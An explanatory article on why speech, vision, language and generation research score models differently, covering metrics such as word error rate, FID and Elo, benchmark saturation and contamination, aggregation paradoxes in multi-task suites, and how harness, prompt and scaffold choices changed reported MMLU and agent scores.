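# How separate evaluation standards for language, audio, vision and generation models affect measured AI progress

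## How language, audio, vision and generation research came to score models differently

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers, such as thousands of photographs labeled with the object in each, or a few hours of speech with a correct transcript. For decades, separate groups of researchers built their own benchmarks and scoring rules for language, for speech and other sound, for images, and later for models that generate pictures, audio or video. Speech researchers count wrong words, image-recognition researchers count correct labels, and developers of picture generators may compare the statistics of whole sets of pictures or ask people which of two pictures they prefer. Developers now build multimodal models, which take in or produce several of these media, so a single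 model is scored under several of these rules.

### From an output to a score

Suppose one model answers a multiple-choice question, transcribes a ten-word recording, and draws a picture from the prompt "a red boat at a pier at dawn".

A multiple-choice question has an answer key, and a model earns the mark if its choice matches the key. A speech recording has a reference transcript typed by a person. Suppose the speaker said "the boat leaves at nine fifteen from the north pier" and the model wrote "the boat leaves at nine fifty from north pier". Its word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) is two in ten, or 20 percent. The wrong time and the missing "the" count equally, though only the wrong time would make a passenger miss the boat. A request for a picture has neither a key nor a reference. Many different pictures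 would satisfy it, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison with any one of them would penalize all the others.

Turning such outputs into a published score involves items, an evaluation protocol, a grader and an aggregate. The items are the questions, clips or prompts. The evaluation protocol is everything besides the items that affects the score, such as the wording of the prompt, the model's settings and the number of attempts. It includes the grader, which is the rule or code that turns an output into a mark. A grader can be a line of code that compares two letters, or it can be a judge model, which is an AI model that grades another model's output. The aggregate combines the marks into an overall score, and there is more than one correct way to calculate it. If a model gets 80 percent on a subject with 900 questions and 40 percent on a subject with 100, pooling the questions gives 76 percent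 and averaging the subjects gives 60. Researchers usually handle all these steps with a harness, which is software that runs a model on benchmarks and computes the scores.

Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, write the grading step as a function. In slightly simplified notation, a grader for a single output computes

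s = M(c, k, r, g)

where c is the context the model received, k the criteria, r a reference answer, g the generated output and s the score. The context, the criteria and the reference are all optional. For the transcript, r does nearly all the work. For the picture there is no r, or none worth having, and researchers have three ways out. They can grade against c and k alone, for instance by asking a judge model whether the boat is red. They can compare two outputs, p = M(c, k, r, g₁, g₂), where p records which one is better. Or they can drop individual outputs altogether and compare a whole set of generated samples G with a whole set of references R. Lan and colleagues call the whole-set method much the coarser, since it assigns no score to any single sample. A developer who learns that a thousand pictures are, as a set, slightly too far from a thousand photographs still does not know which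 pictures are bad.

The pairwise method produces a human preference rating, which estimates a model's strength from many human choices between two outputs. On Chatbot Arena, as *Large multimodal models evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, users vote on two replies without knowing which models wrote them. Leaderboards often report the result as an Elo score, on a scale from competitive chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64 percent. An Elo score is meaningful only relative to the opponents, prompts and voters behind it, and it can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

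One way benchmarks decay in every medium is saturation, when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) gives the example of BIG-Bench Hard, once a leading test of reasoning in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 90.0 percent on it and Google's Gemini 84.0 percent, and researchers had to write a harder version, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A flat curve does not prove saturation, because results also level off when methods stall or researchers lose interest in the test, as *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out. Ott and colleagues consider continued use of a saturated benchmark worse than abandonment, because the remaining gains increasingly come from fitting its quirks. *When AI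 Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of saturation. Accuracy cannot rise above 100 percent and word error rate cannot fall below zero, but Elo scores have no upper limit, so saturation under Elo shows up only as small gaps between the top models.

The other is contamination, in which test items, or material close to them, end up in a model's training data, so the score partly measures memory. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe how the defenses changed. Organizers of early image benchmarks withheld the test labels and graded submissions on their own servers. Once developers began to train on huge, undisclosed collections of web data, researchers could no longer assume a test was clean and turned to looking for overlaps afterward. Writing new questions helps only in part, because a model that has memorized an old chart may answer a new question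 about it from memory. In the November 2026 version of *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) found that 318 of the 358 benchmarks covered reuse existing media.

### How each field got its yardstick

Speech recognition's evaluation practices grew out of a funding problem. In the 1960s the American engineer John Pierce accused speech and language research of "glamour and deceit", and government funding dried up. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017) credits the funding official Charles Wayne with restarting it in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) adds that no other sort of program could have won American funding at the time. This account is largely one participant's recollection. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) gives the same account of machine learning as a whole,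 but cites these two articles for it.

In the 1970s, American groups measured their speech systems on different recordings, and in the early 1980s they had no strong incentive to use a common NATO database. Then the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had the national standards institute, NIST, run the tests. According to Pallett (1989), in a one-page project summary titled *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, the institute wrote a uniform scoring procedure and software for it, and coordinated rounds of tests in March and October 1987. The four laboratories in the early rounds, BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI, used the same recordings and scoring software and had the same funder.

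Word error rate suited this arrangement because software could compute it and program managers could track it from year to year. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's own account, reports a lowest error rate of 27 percent on radio business news in a 1995 pilot and 13.5 percent on broadcast news in 1998. When error rates fell far enough, managers moved the laboratories on to harder material. In 1998 NIST also tested whether people could search recordings using automatic transcripts. It scored the searches by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant stories rank near the top. A University of Massachusetts group scored 0.567 on perfect transcripts and 0.508 on a recognizer's flawed ones. Search quality declined only gradually over a wide range of word error rates, and errors in names of people, places and organizations mattered more than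 the overall count. Speech researchers therefore knew by the end of the 1990s that word error rate only loosely predicted how well a recognizer would serve at least one use, search. They kept the measure, presumably because it still ranked recognizers.

Vision's scoring rules came from annual competitions. The PASCAL VOC challenge ran from 2005 to 2012 with 20 categories of object, fixed divisions between training and test images, and a central evaluation server. Its organizers graded models that draw boxes around objects by dividing the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap by the total area the two cover, and they counted a ratio of at least 0.5 as a hit. The other rules came from ImageNet, a database that grew to more than 14 million labeled images. From 2010 its yearly challenge used 1,000 categories and two scores. Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's best guess, while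 top-5 accuracy gives credit if the right label is among its five most confident guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet brought the top-5 error down to 15.3 percent, which Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj put at 10.8 points better than the runner-up. After that result, few people in the field doubted that a leaderboard on a fixed test set could detect a real advance.

Language research had its own government evaluations. In *Automatic language and information processing*, Sparck Jones (2001) wrote that DARPA's conferences had brought systematic, long-running evaluation to the field, and that others credited them with better task performance. She also wrote that these laboratory tests made very strong assumptions. For a long time the usual test was a benchmark for one task, such as translation or summarizing, and graders often counted the word sequences an output shared with a reference.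 According to Ott and colleagues, researchers created new language benchmarks fastest between 2015 and 2018, in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarization. In 2020 researchers created fewer and concentrated on inference and reasoning, probably because models were becoming more capable in those areas.

By then one language model could attempt almost any of these tasks, because both the tasks and the answers could be written as text. This made it practical to use multi-task suites, which are collections of benchmarks on many tasks, usually summarized in one score or ranking. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, became the best-known example. Multiple choice let researchers use code to check a language model's answers against a key, as they had always done in image classification. But it tests how well a model chooses answers, when most people use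 language models to write them.

Researchers who built image generators had no such answer key, and at first they borrowed ImageNet, a dataset designed for recognizing objects, as a standard test bed. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, uses one image-recognition network to measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. Li and colleagues write that distances of this kind capture how realistic a set of pictures looks but miss factual and causal errors. For example, a convincing photograph of the wrong boat doesn't worsen the score. Human votes and, more recently, judge models catch some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues compare the older way of testing understanding to a quiz, and testing generation to submitting a portfolio. They also expect the two to converge, because judging a generated picture well requires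 a model that understands pictures.

### Why the rules differ

The type of output explains the broadest split in scoring. Grading changes even within a single field when the output changes, which is rough evidence that habit is not the only cause. Speech researchers grade transcripts by word error rate, but the spoken-conversation benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey measure turn-taking and the delay after an interruption, and use judge models to grade the content. Language researchers grade translations against references, and chat replies by votes or a judge.

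The number of right outputs seems to matter less, though, than whether anyone can easily check one. Eight benchmarks in the survey ask a model to turn an image into a program, for example to rebuild a web page from a screenshot. Many different programs would do, just as many pictures would satisfy the request for a red boat, but graders can often run the program and compare the image it produces with the target.

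The cost of grading therefore deserves more weight than it usually gets. Lan and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but expensive and impossible to reproduce exactly. Of the 358 benchmarks that Li and colleagues coded, only 20 document human raters, while 135 use judge models and 312 use fixed rules (many use more than one method). Judge models appear in 23 of the 31 generation benchmarks (74 percent) and 37 of the 107 understanding benchmarks (35 percent). Cost also shapes tests that have answer keys. Fifty of the survey's 73 reasoning benchmarks check only the final answer, which the survey attributes to the price of annotation, since an exam's answer key is easy to collect and verified intermediate steps are not. One curator coded the grading methods, with no second coder to measure agreement, so small differences between these counts mean little, but the gap between generation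 and understanding benchmarks is not small.

The age of a field's benchmarks only weakly explains how it scores models. Speech has had common tests since 1987 and vision since 2005, while most of the multimodal generation benchmarks in the survey date from 2025 or 2026. But speech, the oldest of these traditions, also kept to a single number the longest. Age seems to entrench a metric more than refine it, since a laboratory that has reported word error rates for ten years has a reason to keep reporting them. The size of a research community explains even less, at least about where its datasets come from. Across all the research tasks they studied, Koch and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of a task's literature and its reliance on other tasks' datasets (Kendall's τ of −0.008, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 a perfect one).

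The remaining cause is the use of separate venues and datasets, which is what people most often mean when they speak of separate research communities. It is also the hardest to isolate, because speech, vision and language researchers not only went to different conferences but also worked on different outputs. Bibliometricians have been able to count which datasets each group uses.

### Whose datasets do researchers use?

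The two main studies are now dated. Koch and colleagues cover 2015 to 2020, and Ott and colleagues used data up to mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Both relied on Papers With Code, a community-edited catalogue of papers, datasets and results, so they do not confirm each other independently. Neither gives separate figures for speech.

To measure concentration, Koch and colleagues took the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, and applied it to datasets. If xᵢ is the number of times papers on a task used dataset i, n the number of datasets and x̄ the average use, then

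G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

with a correction factor of n/(n−1) for small samples. Zero means that papers use all datasets equally often, and 1 that they all use the same one. With only two datasets, a split of eight uses to two gives 0.60. That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the authors estimated a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was slower in language tasks, although how much slower, and even whether concentration there rose at all, depended on the statistical model.

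They also distinguished datasets that researchers created for a task from datasets they borrowed from another task. The figures below are medians across tasks.

| Field | Share of dataset use that draws on other tasks' datasets | Share of datasets in use that researchers created for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

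Vision researchers borrowed many of their datasets from other tasks, while language researchers mostly made their own. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49 percent of its papers evaluating on datasets developed for image generation. Only one of its most-used datasets, a collection of faces called FFHQ, was made for that purpose. Koch and colleagues suggest that language research may differ because its communities are larger and more coherent or because text is easier to collect and label, without settling on either explanation. They also don't call borrowing bad. Some of it consists of adding new annotations to old images, which can be sensible, and the catalogue does not distinguish this from reusing a dataset unchanged.

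Ott and colleagues examined 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 in vision and 1,318 in language. Only about half had results from three or more dates. Research was concentrated on a minority of them. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the top 22 percent in language and the top 21 percent in vision drew as many papers as all the rest.

Later studies also suggest that dataset use is concentrated, but they do not repeat the comparison between fields. In every field that *DataFinder* (2023) examined, more than half of the papers with a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that downloads of 24,065 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face followed a power law across task domains, with a few datasets accounting for most downloads. Download counts do not show how often a dataset is used for evaluation, however. In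 neuromorphic computing, a small field whose hardware imitates nerve cells, *LAND* (2026) counted about 14 datasets cited for each new one released.

This evidence shows that research communities rely on a few datasets, and that language and vision researchers differed in where they found theirs, but it doesn't show that separate venues caused the different metrics. Koch and colleagues tracked datasets moving between tasks, but no one in this literature tracked graders or protocols moving between speech, vision and language. There is better evidence that the metrics differ because of output type and grading cost.

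### The imbalance in 2026

Benchmarks remain unevenly spread across tasks and media, even with multimodal models. Li and colleagues assigned each of their 358 peer-reviewed benchmarks to one main group: 107 test understanding, 99 applications, 73 reasoning, 48 trustworthiness and safety, and 31 generation. Of the 31 generation benchmarks, 13 require text or code and 18 require pictures, video, speech or a mixture of media. Only 7 of the 107 understanding benchmarks cover combined audio-visual input or a wider mix of media. Across the whole collection, still images appear in 243 benchmarks, video in 73 and audio in 27.

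These numbers cover only benchmarks first released between 2024 and 2026 that involve at least one medium other than text and that test multimodal language models, unified generators, robot-control models or multimodal evaluators. They exclude unrefereed preprints and test sets that appear only as a by-product of a paper about a model. Benchmarks for standalone text-to-image models are treated separately. Much of the established testing of speech recognition and image generation is therefore missing, and 107 to 31 is not the ratio of all understanding tests to all generation tests. The search was also not exhaustive, and the paper names eligible benchmarks that it missed.

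The survey counts benchmarks that test both understanding and generation under generation, so its sorting rule does not create the gap in generation. But it counts all safety tests under safety, whatever their medium. These include at least two audio-visual benchmarks on sounds and sights that models hallucinate, so the count of seven audio-visual benchmarks is too low. Even if the true figure were twice as high, developers would find far fewer peer-reviewed tests of processing video and audio together than of interpreting a single image. The gap in generation is also narrowing. The survey has 5 generation benchmarks from 2024, 17 from 2025 and 9 from 2026 up to November.

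Many researchers consider this situation harmful as well as untidy. Li and colleagues write that the abundance of benchmarks with distinct goals fragments research and takes up considerable time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Evaluating Multimodal Foundation Models*, an anonymous conference submission, calls the existing metrics and benchmarks plentiful but fragmented, and the MixEval-X paper attributes the problem to communities with different protocols and levels of maturity. None of them quantifies the harm. The underlying worry is that inconsistent signals mislead development. Ott and colleagues write that benchmarks "do not only measure, but also steer progress in AI". A team keeps the training run that scores best, collects data where scores lag and stops work where they look saturated. A team that sees 85 percent on an exam, a 6 percent word error rate and an Elo score of 1,150 for pictures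 has no common scale for deciding which ability needs work.

It does not follow that fragmentation slows progress. Showing that would require comparing the field with one that used shared standards. Speech recognition gives some reason to doubt it, since the field had its own metric and still halved its best reported error rate in three years, though the test material changed and the models had more training data. The claim that fragmentation misdirects development is narrower and easier to test. Supporting it would require one model with two scores that should agree but don't, and a development decision that depends on which score the team uses.

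## Language models: multi-task suites and three versions of one test

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, when one program ran the test and 48.8 percent when another did. Two scores for one model should be easiest to reconcile in language, where researchers have the most developed multi-task suites, the questions and answers are all text, and many tests have an answer key. Years of work on those suites had not prevented the gap, partly because researchers had built them to solve a different problem.

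### One task or many

The problem was that a model built to detect the mood of film reviews could top the benchmark for that task and be useless for anything else. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) therefore combined nine English tasks in *GLUE*, hoping to reward models that carry over what they learn from one task to another. In seven of the tasks, a model compares two pieces of text, for instance to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. In the other two, it judges whether a single sentence is grammatical or whether it is favorable to a film.

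Some of the scores for these tasks were percentages of correct answers and others were correlations, which can fall below zero. Wang and colleagues averaged them despite the different units, giving each task equal weight. The smallest test set had 146 items and the largest 391,000, so one answer in the smallest changed the overall score about as much as 2,700 answers in the largest.

GLUE also includes a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, tagged by features such as negation and quantifiers, which doesn't count toward the average score. The baseline models did well on examples where the wording gave strong clues and struggled when the answer depended on logic. Narrow tests are good at revealing this kind of difference, which an average of nine tasks could not have shown.

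Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, recorded that the best GLUE average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. Non-experts given brief instructions and 20 examples per task averaged 87.1. Researchers released a harder suite, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models reached roughly human level on it in about a year. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, concluded that such tests were missing important parts of language understanding, and assembled MMLU from 15,908 questions, many of them from practice exams. Language researchers had gone through three prominent suites in about two years, and average scores could not be compared across them.

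MMLU's first results showed the value of testing many subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, but its accuracy ranged from 69 percent in US foreign policy to 26 percent in college chemistry. A test of either subject alone would have given a badly misleading picture of its overall performance.

This breadth often makes a suite's scores on individual subjects less precise. An MMLU subject may have as few as 100 test questions. If a model gets half of them right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a lead of five points in one subject may well be luck. With 5,400 questions, the size of one of GLUE's test sets, the margin is about 1.3 points. A team that needs a model for contract law will learn more from a large benchmark on contract law than from the few legal subjects in a general exam.

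Breadth is also of little use if developers test each model on a different selection of tasks. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, introduced a suite and harness called HELM with 16 core "scenarios", each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language. Before their work, the average model had results on only 17.9 percent of these scenarios. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the average to 96.0 percent.

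The HELM researchers measured seven properties in each scenario where possible, including accuracy, robustness to disturbances such as typos, and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The accuracy of TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, fell from 72.6 percent to 38.9 percent on questions about stories when the researchers disturbed the text. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, but better calibrated on another test, OpenBookQA. Anyone who used only one of those tests could have drawn a general conclusion that the other contradicts. However, these conditions were standard only within HELM, and other researchers kept using their own.

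### Adding up the tasks

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks and the scores, there is still the matter of who wins. Suppose two models take three tests:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 | 1 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 2 |

Model A has the higher mean, but model B wins more tasks. B also has the higher median, 70 to 60, while A is barely ahead on the geometric mean, 68.7 to 68.3. A's higher mean comes from its lead on task 1, so ranking by mean makes sense if 20 points there are worth more than 15 points spread over the other two tasks. If the scales are not comparable, it makes sense to count wins, which ignores the size of every lead. GLUE ranks models by mean score, and HELM ranks them by mean win rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes mean win rate as comparing models against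 one another in each scenario and averaging how often each one wins. A third option is to use statistical capability indices, which estimate how hard each test is.

Changes that should be irrelevant can reverse both rankings. Suppose someone replaces a third of the correct answers in task 1 with random ones. Model A is still better at task 1, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to about 13. That is less than B's combined lead of 15 on the other tasks, so B now has the higher mean. Or suppose two more models are compared, each scoring 80, 50 and 50 on the three tasks. Model A beats both of them on every task, while B loses to both on task 1. Against all opponents, A now wins seven comparisons out of nine and B wins six, so A overtakes B in wins even though neither model's scores have changed.

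Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that benchmarks which combine only rankings cannot escape such problems entirely. They treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, and apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections from around 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

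- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- A model that beats another on every task finishes ahead of it.
- No single task dictates the outcome.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models take part.

Counting wins breaks the last condition, as the example of the two newcomers above shows. The theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the scores themselves.

Zhang and Hardt also report a trade-off between the diversity of a suite and the stability of its ranking. This part of their paper is an experiment, and they did not prove that the trade-off must hold. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

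W = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To get S, one adds up each model's ranks over all tasks, then sums the squared distances of these totals from their average. W is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. For suites that use averages, Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mixture of random labels that would reverse the most pairs of models. They could reverse 12 percent of pairs on SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models with six very different tasks and a diversity of 0.82, they could reverse 54 percent.

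Diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96 across the suites that use averages, though the plots also include artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which may have raised that figure. The correlation was 0.61 for eleven benchmarks that count wins, where the researchers added weaker models and tracked changes in the order of the top fifth. All of these results are worst cases. The search could leave as little as 1 percent of a task's labels intact, a much higher error rate than in any respectable test. But even when at least half the labels in every task had to stay correct, the search could move one of the Open LLM Leaderboard's 100 models by about 45 places.

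Task weights hardly matter when every task produces the same ranking of models, but when the rankings differ, any change in the weights can change which model comes first. Zhang and Hardt also split ImageNet, a single-task benchmark, into 20 parts and treated each as a task, and the resulting ranking was very stable. Researchers who use a task-specific benchmark get a dependable ranking but learn about only one task.

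### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks in a suite also affects which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of some 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of one architecture, so their scores were presumably close and easy to reorder. A more varied set of models would probably have produced fewer winners.

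They found the same problem in vision. When 32 models were ranked on a suite of 19 image tasks, the ranking by a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 (Kendall's τ again) with the ranking by all tasks, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. A different model ranked first in each of the suite's three groups of tasks: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and the structure of scenes.

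Dehghani and colleagues worry most about how this affects research. Most GLUE tasks involve matching two texts, which favors models that can relate every word of one text to every word of the other, as Transformers do. Reviewers came to expect GLUE results, so a new kind of model had to do well at matching to get attention. Dehghani and colleagues argue that researchers might have put more work into convolutional networks for language if the suite had used other, equally reasonable tasks. This is plausible but can't be tested directly.

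Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests because, by 2024, models had reached baseline human performance on several of them and some newer models showed signs of contamination. Some models moved by as many as 59 places in the rankings, according to the news report *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Part of that movement may be a correction, if the models that fell had memorized the old questions.

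Careful task selection can make rankings depend less on which tasks happen to be chosen. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways to pick a small subset of tasks that preserves the ranking from a full benchmark. With random subsets, the correlation between the two rankings fell as low as 0.54. With tasks of medium difficulty, it averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. This only helps reproduce the full benchmark's ranking with fewer tasks, and the full benchmark may itself contain the wrong tasks.

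### One exam, three programs

None of this explains LLaMA-65B's two scores, because the tasks, questions and answer key were the same both times. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU scores for the LLaMA models were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated and published its findings in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

The leaderboard ran MMLU with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program from the nonprofit group EleutherAI. Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators wrote at Berkeley, and HELM had a third version of the test. Hugging Face ran all three versions on the same models and compared them step by step.

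The prompts differed slightly. The Berkeley version opened with a line naming the subject of the exam, followed by the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". HELM added "Question:" and an extra space. The EleutherAI version left out the opening line and put "Question:" before the question and "Choices:" before the options. All three showed the model five solved examples first.

The programs differed much more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and those probabilities can be turned into a choice of A, B, C or D in several ways. Suppose the correct answer is A, and after "Answer:" a model gives A 20 percent, B 15 percent, C and D 5 percent each, and some irrelevant word 30 percent.

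- The Berkeley code compared only the four letters. A has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the mark.
- HELM took whatever the model would actually write next. That is the irrelevant word, so the model gets nothing.
- The EleutherAI code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. To get these it multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, or rather added their logarithms. If the text of A is long and unusual, with a probability of one in a million, and the text of B is short and common, with a probability of one in ten thousand, then B comes out ahead and the model gets nothing.

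A programmer can divide the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens so that long answers are at less of a disadvantage, which creates yet another version of the test. These are Hugging Face's results, in percent:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
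| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The Berkeley code and HELM gave every model scores within 2.4 points of each other, while the EleutherAI harness gave different results. Compared with the Berkeley code, the harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points but raised Falcon-7B's by almost 10, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 38 points to 19. Perhaps the weakest models could recognize a plausible sentence but had not learned to connect it with a letter, in which case comparing whole answers would help them.

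The models' ranking also changed between versions. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points on the EleutherAI harness but lost by 6.6 on HELM and 7.8 on the Berkeley code. Among the small models, Falcon-7B led LLaMA-7B by less than a point on the EleutherAI harness but trailed it by almost 10 on the Berkeley code. A team choosing a base model, a general-purpose model to train further for its own product, could have picked either family depending on which version of the MMLU score it used.

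Hugging Face changed the prompt and the way of reading answers at the same time, so the published account does not show how much of the gap came from each. A problem with splitting text into tokens may also have contributed. In a discussion on the leaderboard's site, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the leaderboard's version of the harness had this problem and that a later version would raise LLaMA models' scores by around five points on average. Volunteers rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU test to match the Berkeley version, and Hugging Face reran all the models.

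Hugging Face illustrates the danger for training with a hypothetical team that reproduces LLaMA-65B perfectly, gets 48.8 percent on the EleutherAI harness, compares this with the published figure and concludes that its training has failed. Abandoning a good training recipe for this reason would waste months of work and a great deal of money. The usual remedy is to run both models on one harness with the same settings. That would have prevented the team's mistake, but it would not have settled whether LLaMA or Falcon was better, because each harness treated the two models alike and the harnesses still gave conflicting results. When a decision depends on a few points, it is safer to also try a second way of reading the models' answers.

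No way of scoring the test is obviously correct. Comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters does not require a model to produce a valid answer, which may help weak models too much, and some companies do not reveal those probabilities. Scoring what the model writes is closer to ordinary use but penalizes correct answers that are phrased in an unexpected way.

### The gaps that remain

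The models in that table are long obsolete, and MMLU is too easy to separate today's best models. But published scores and reruns still disagree, though usually by less. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) tested 25 models with the same prompts and published every prompt and answer. Their results were within two points of the developer's for 18 of the models, and the largest difference among all 25 was 5.0 points.

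The differences were systematic, however. All eight models available only through their developers' services, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower in the rerun, by about three points on average, while most of the downloadable models scored slightly higher. The developers may have chosen prompts that suited their own models, or the standard prompts may have suited those models badly. For example, Mai and Liang had to add an instruction for Claude 3 because it answered in full sentences instead of single letters. Claude 2.1 led the downloadable Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the developers' figures but trailed it by 4.3 points on HELM.

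Prompting methods can affect scores even more than harnesses do. Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04 percent on MMLU and compared this with the 86.4 percent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But Google had let Gemini reason step by step and used a special procedure for uncertain answers, while GPT-4 was given only five examples. With five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4.

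Proposals for a common standard have not ended the differences in how language models are tested. *OLMES* (2024) lists results for the same tasks obtained with different numbers and sources of examples, question formats and treatments of answer length, and proposes one documented set of choices. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running since June 1, 2026, but they do not add features or new leaderboard results. By then the project had expanded to other media, and Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists versions for image understanding, image generation and audio.

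Recent reruns agree closely with earlier scores on some tests but not on others. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares 18 published scores of language models with new measurements of the same models. The median difference is about two points, but on two programming tests it is about 13. Dream-7B dropped from 57.9 to 44.5 percent on the programming test HumanEval because its developers had used different settings for generating and cleaning up the code. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own measurements of three models with HELM's, and excludes four benchmarks on which the models came out in a different order. It attributes the discrepancy to the models' failure to answer in the required format, which distorted the scores. With only three models, a swap can easily happen by chance, but the two sets of scores were also much further apart on those four benchmarks than on the rest.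 Code used to grade answers has caused similar problems in image question answering.

The largest gaps now appear in tests of agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or code editor. An agent needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model its tools, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standardized scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own. According to the paper, researchers often present improvements of two to four points as real advances.

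*Harness-Bench* (2026) reports results for many pairs of models and scaffolds. For nine models, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on general tasks, and for a Qwen model they differed by 39.2 points. GLM-5.3 scored 2.4 points higher than GLM-5.3-Flash with one scaffold and 5.4 points lower with another.

The comparison with MMLU is limited because programmers do use Anthropic's scaffold and benefit from the extra 9.5 points, whereas nobody uses a chatbot by comparing the probabilities of four letters. It is still a mistake to attribute those points to the model and expect them to carry over to a different scaffold.

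### Recording how a score came about

If researchers cannot all test under the same conditions, they can at least record the conditions they used, but most harnesses make this harder than it should be. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of the harnesses in use, found that they support reporting less than any other stage of evaluation, and that only 8.8 percent can automatically warn a team when a model does worse than in an earlier run.

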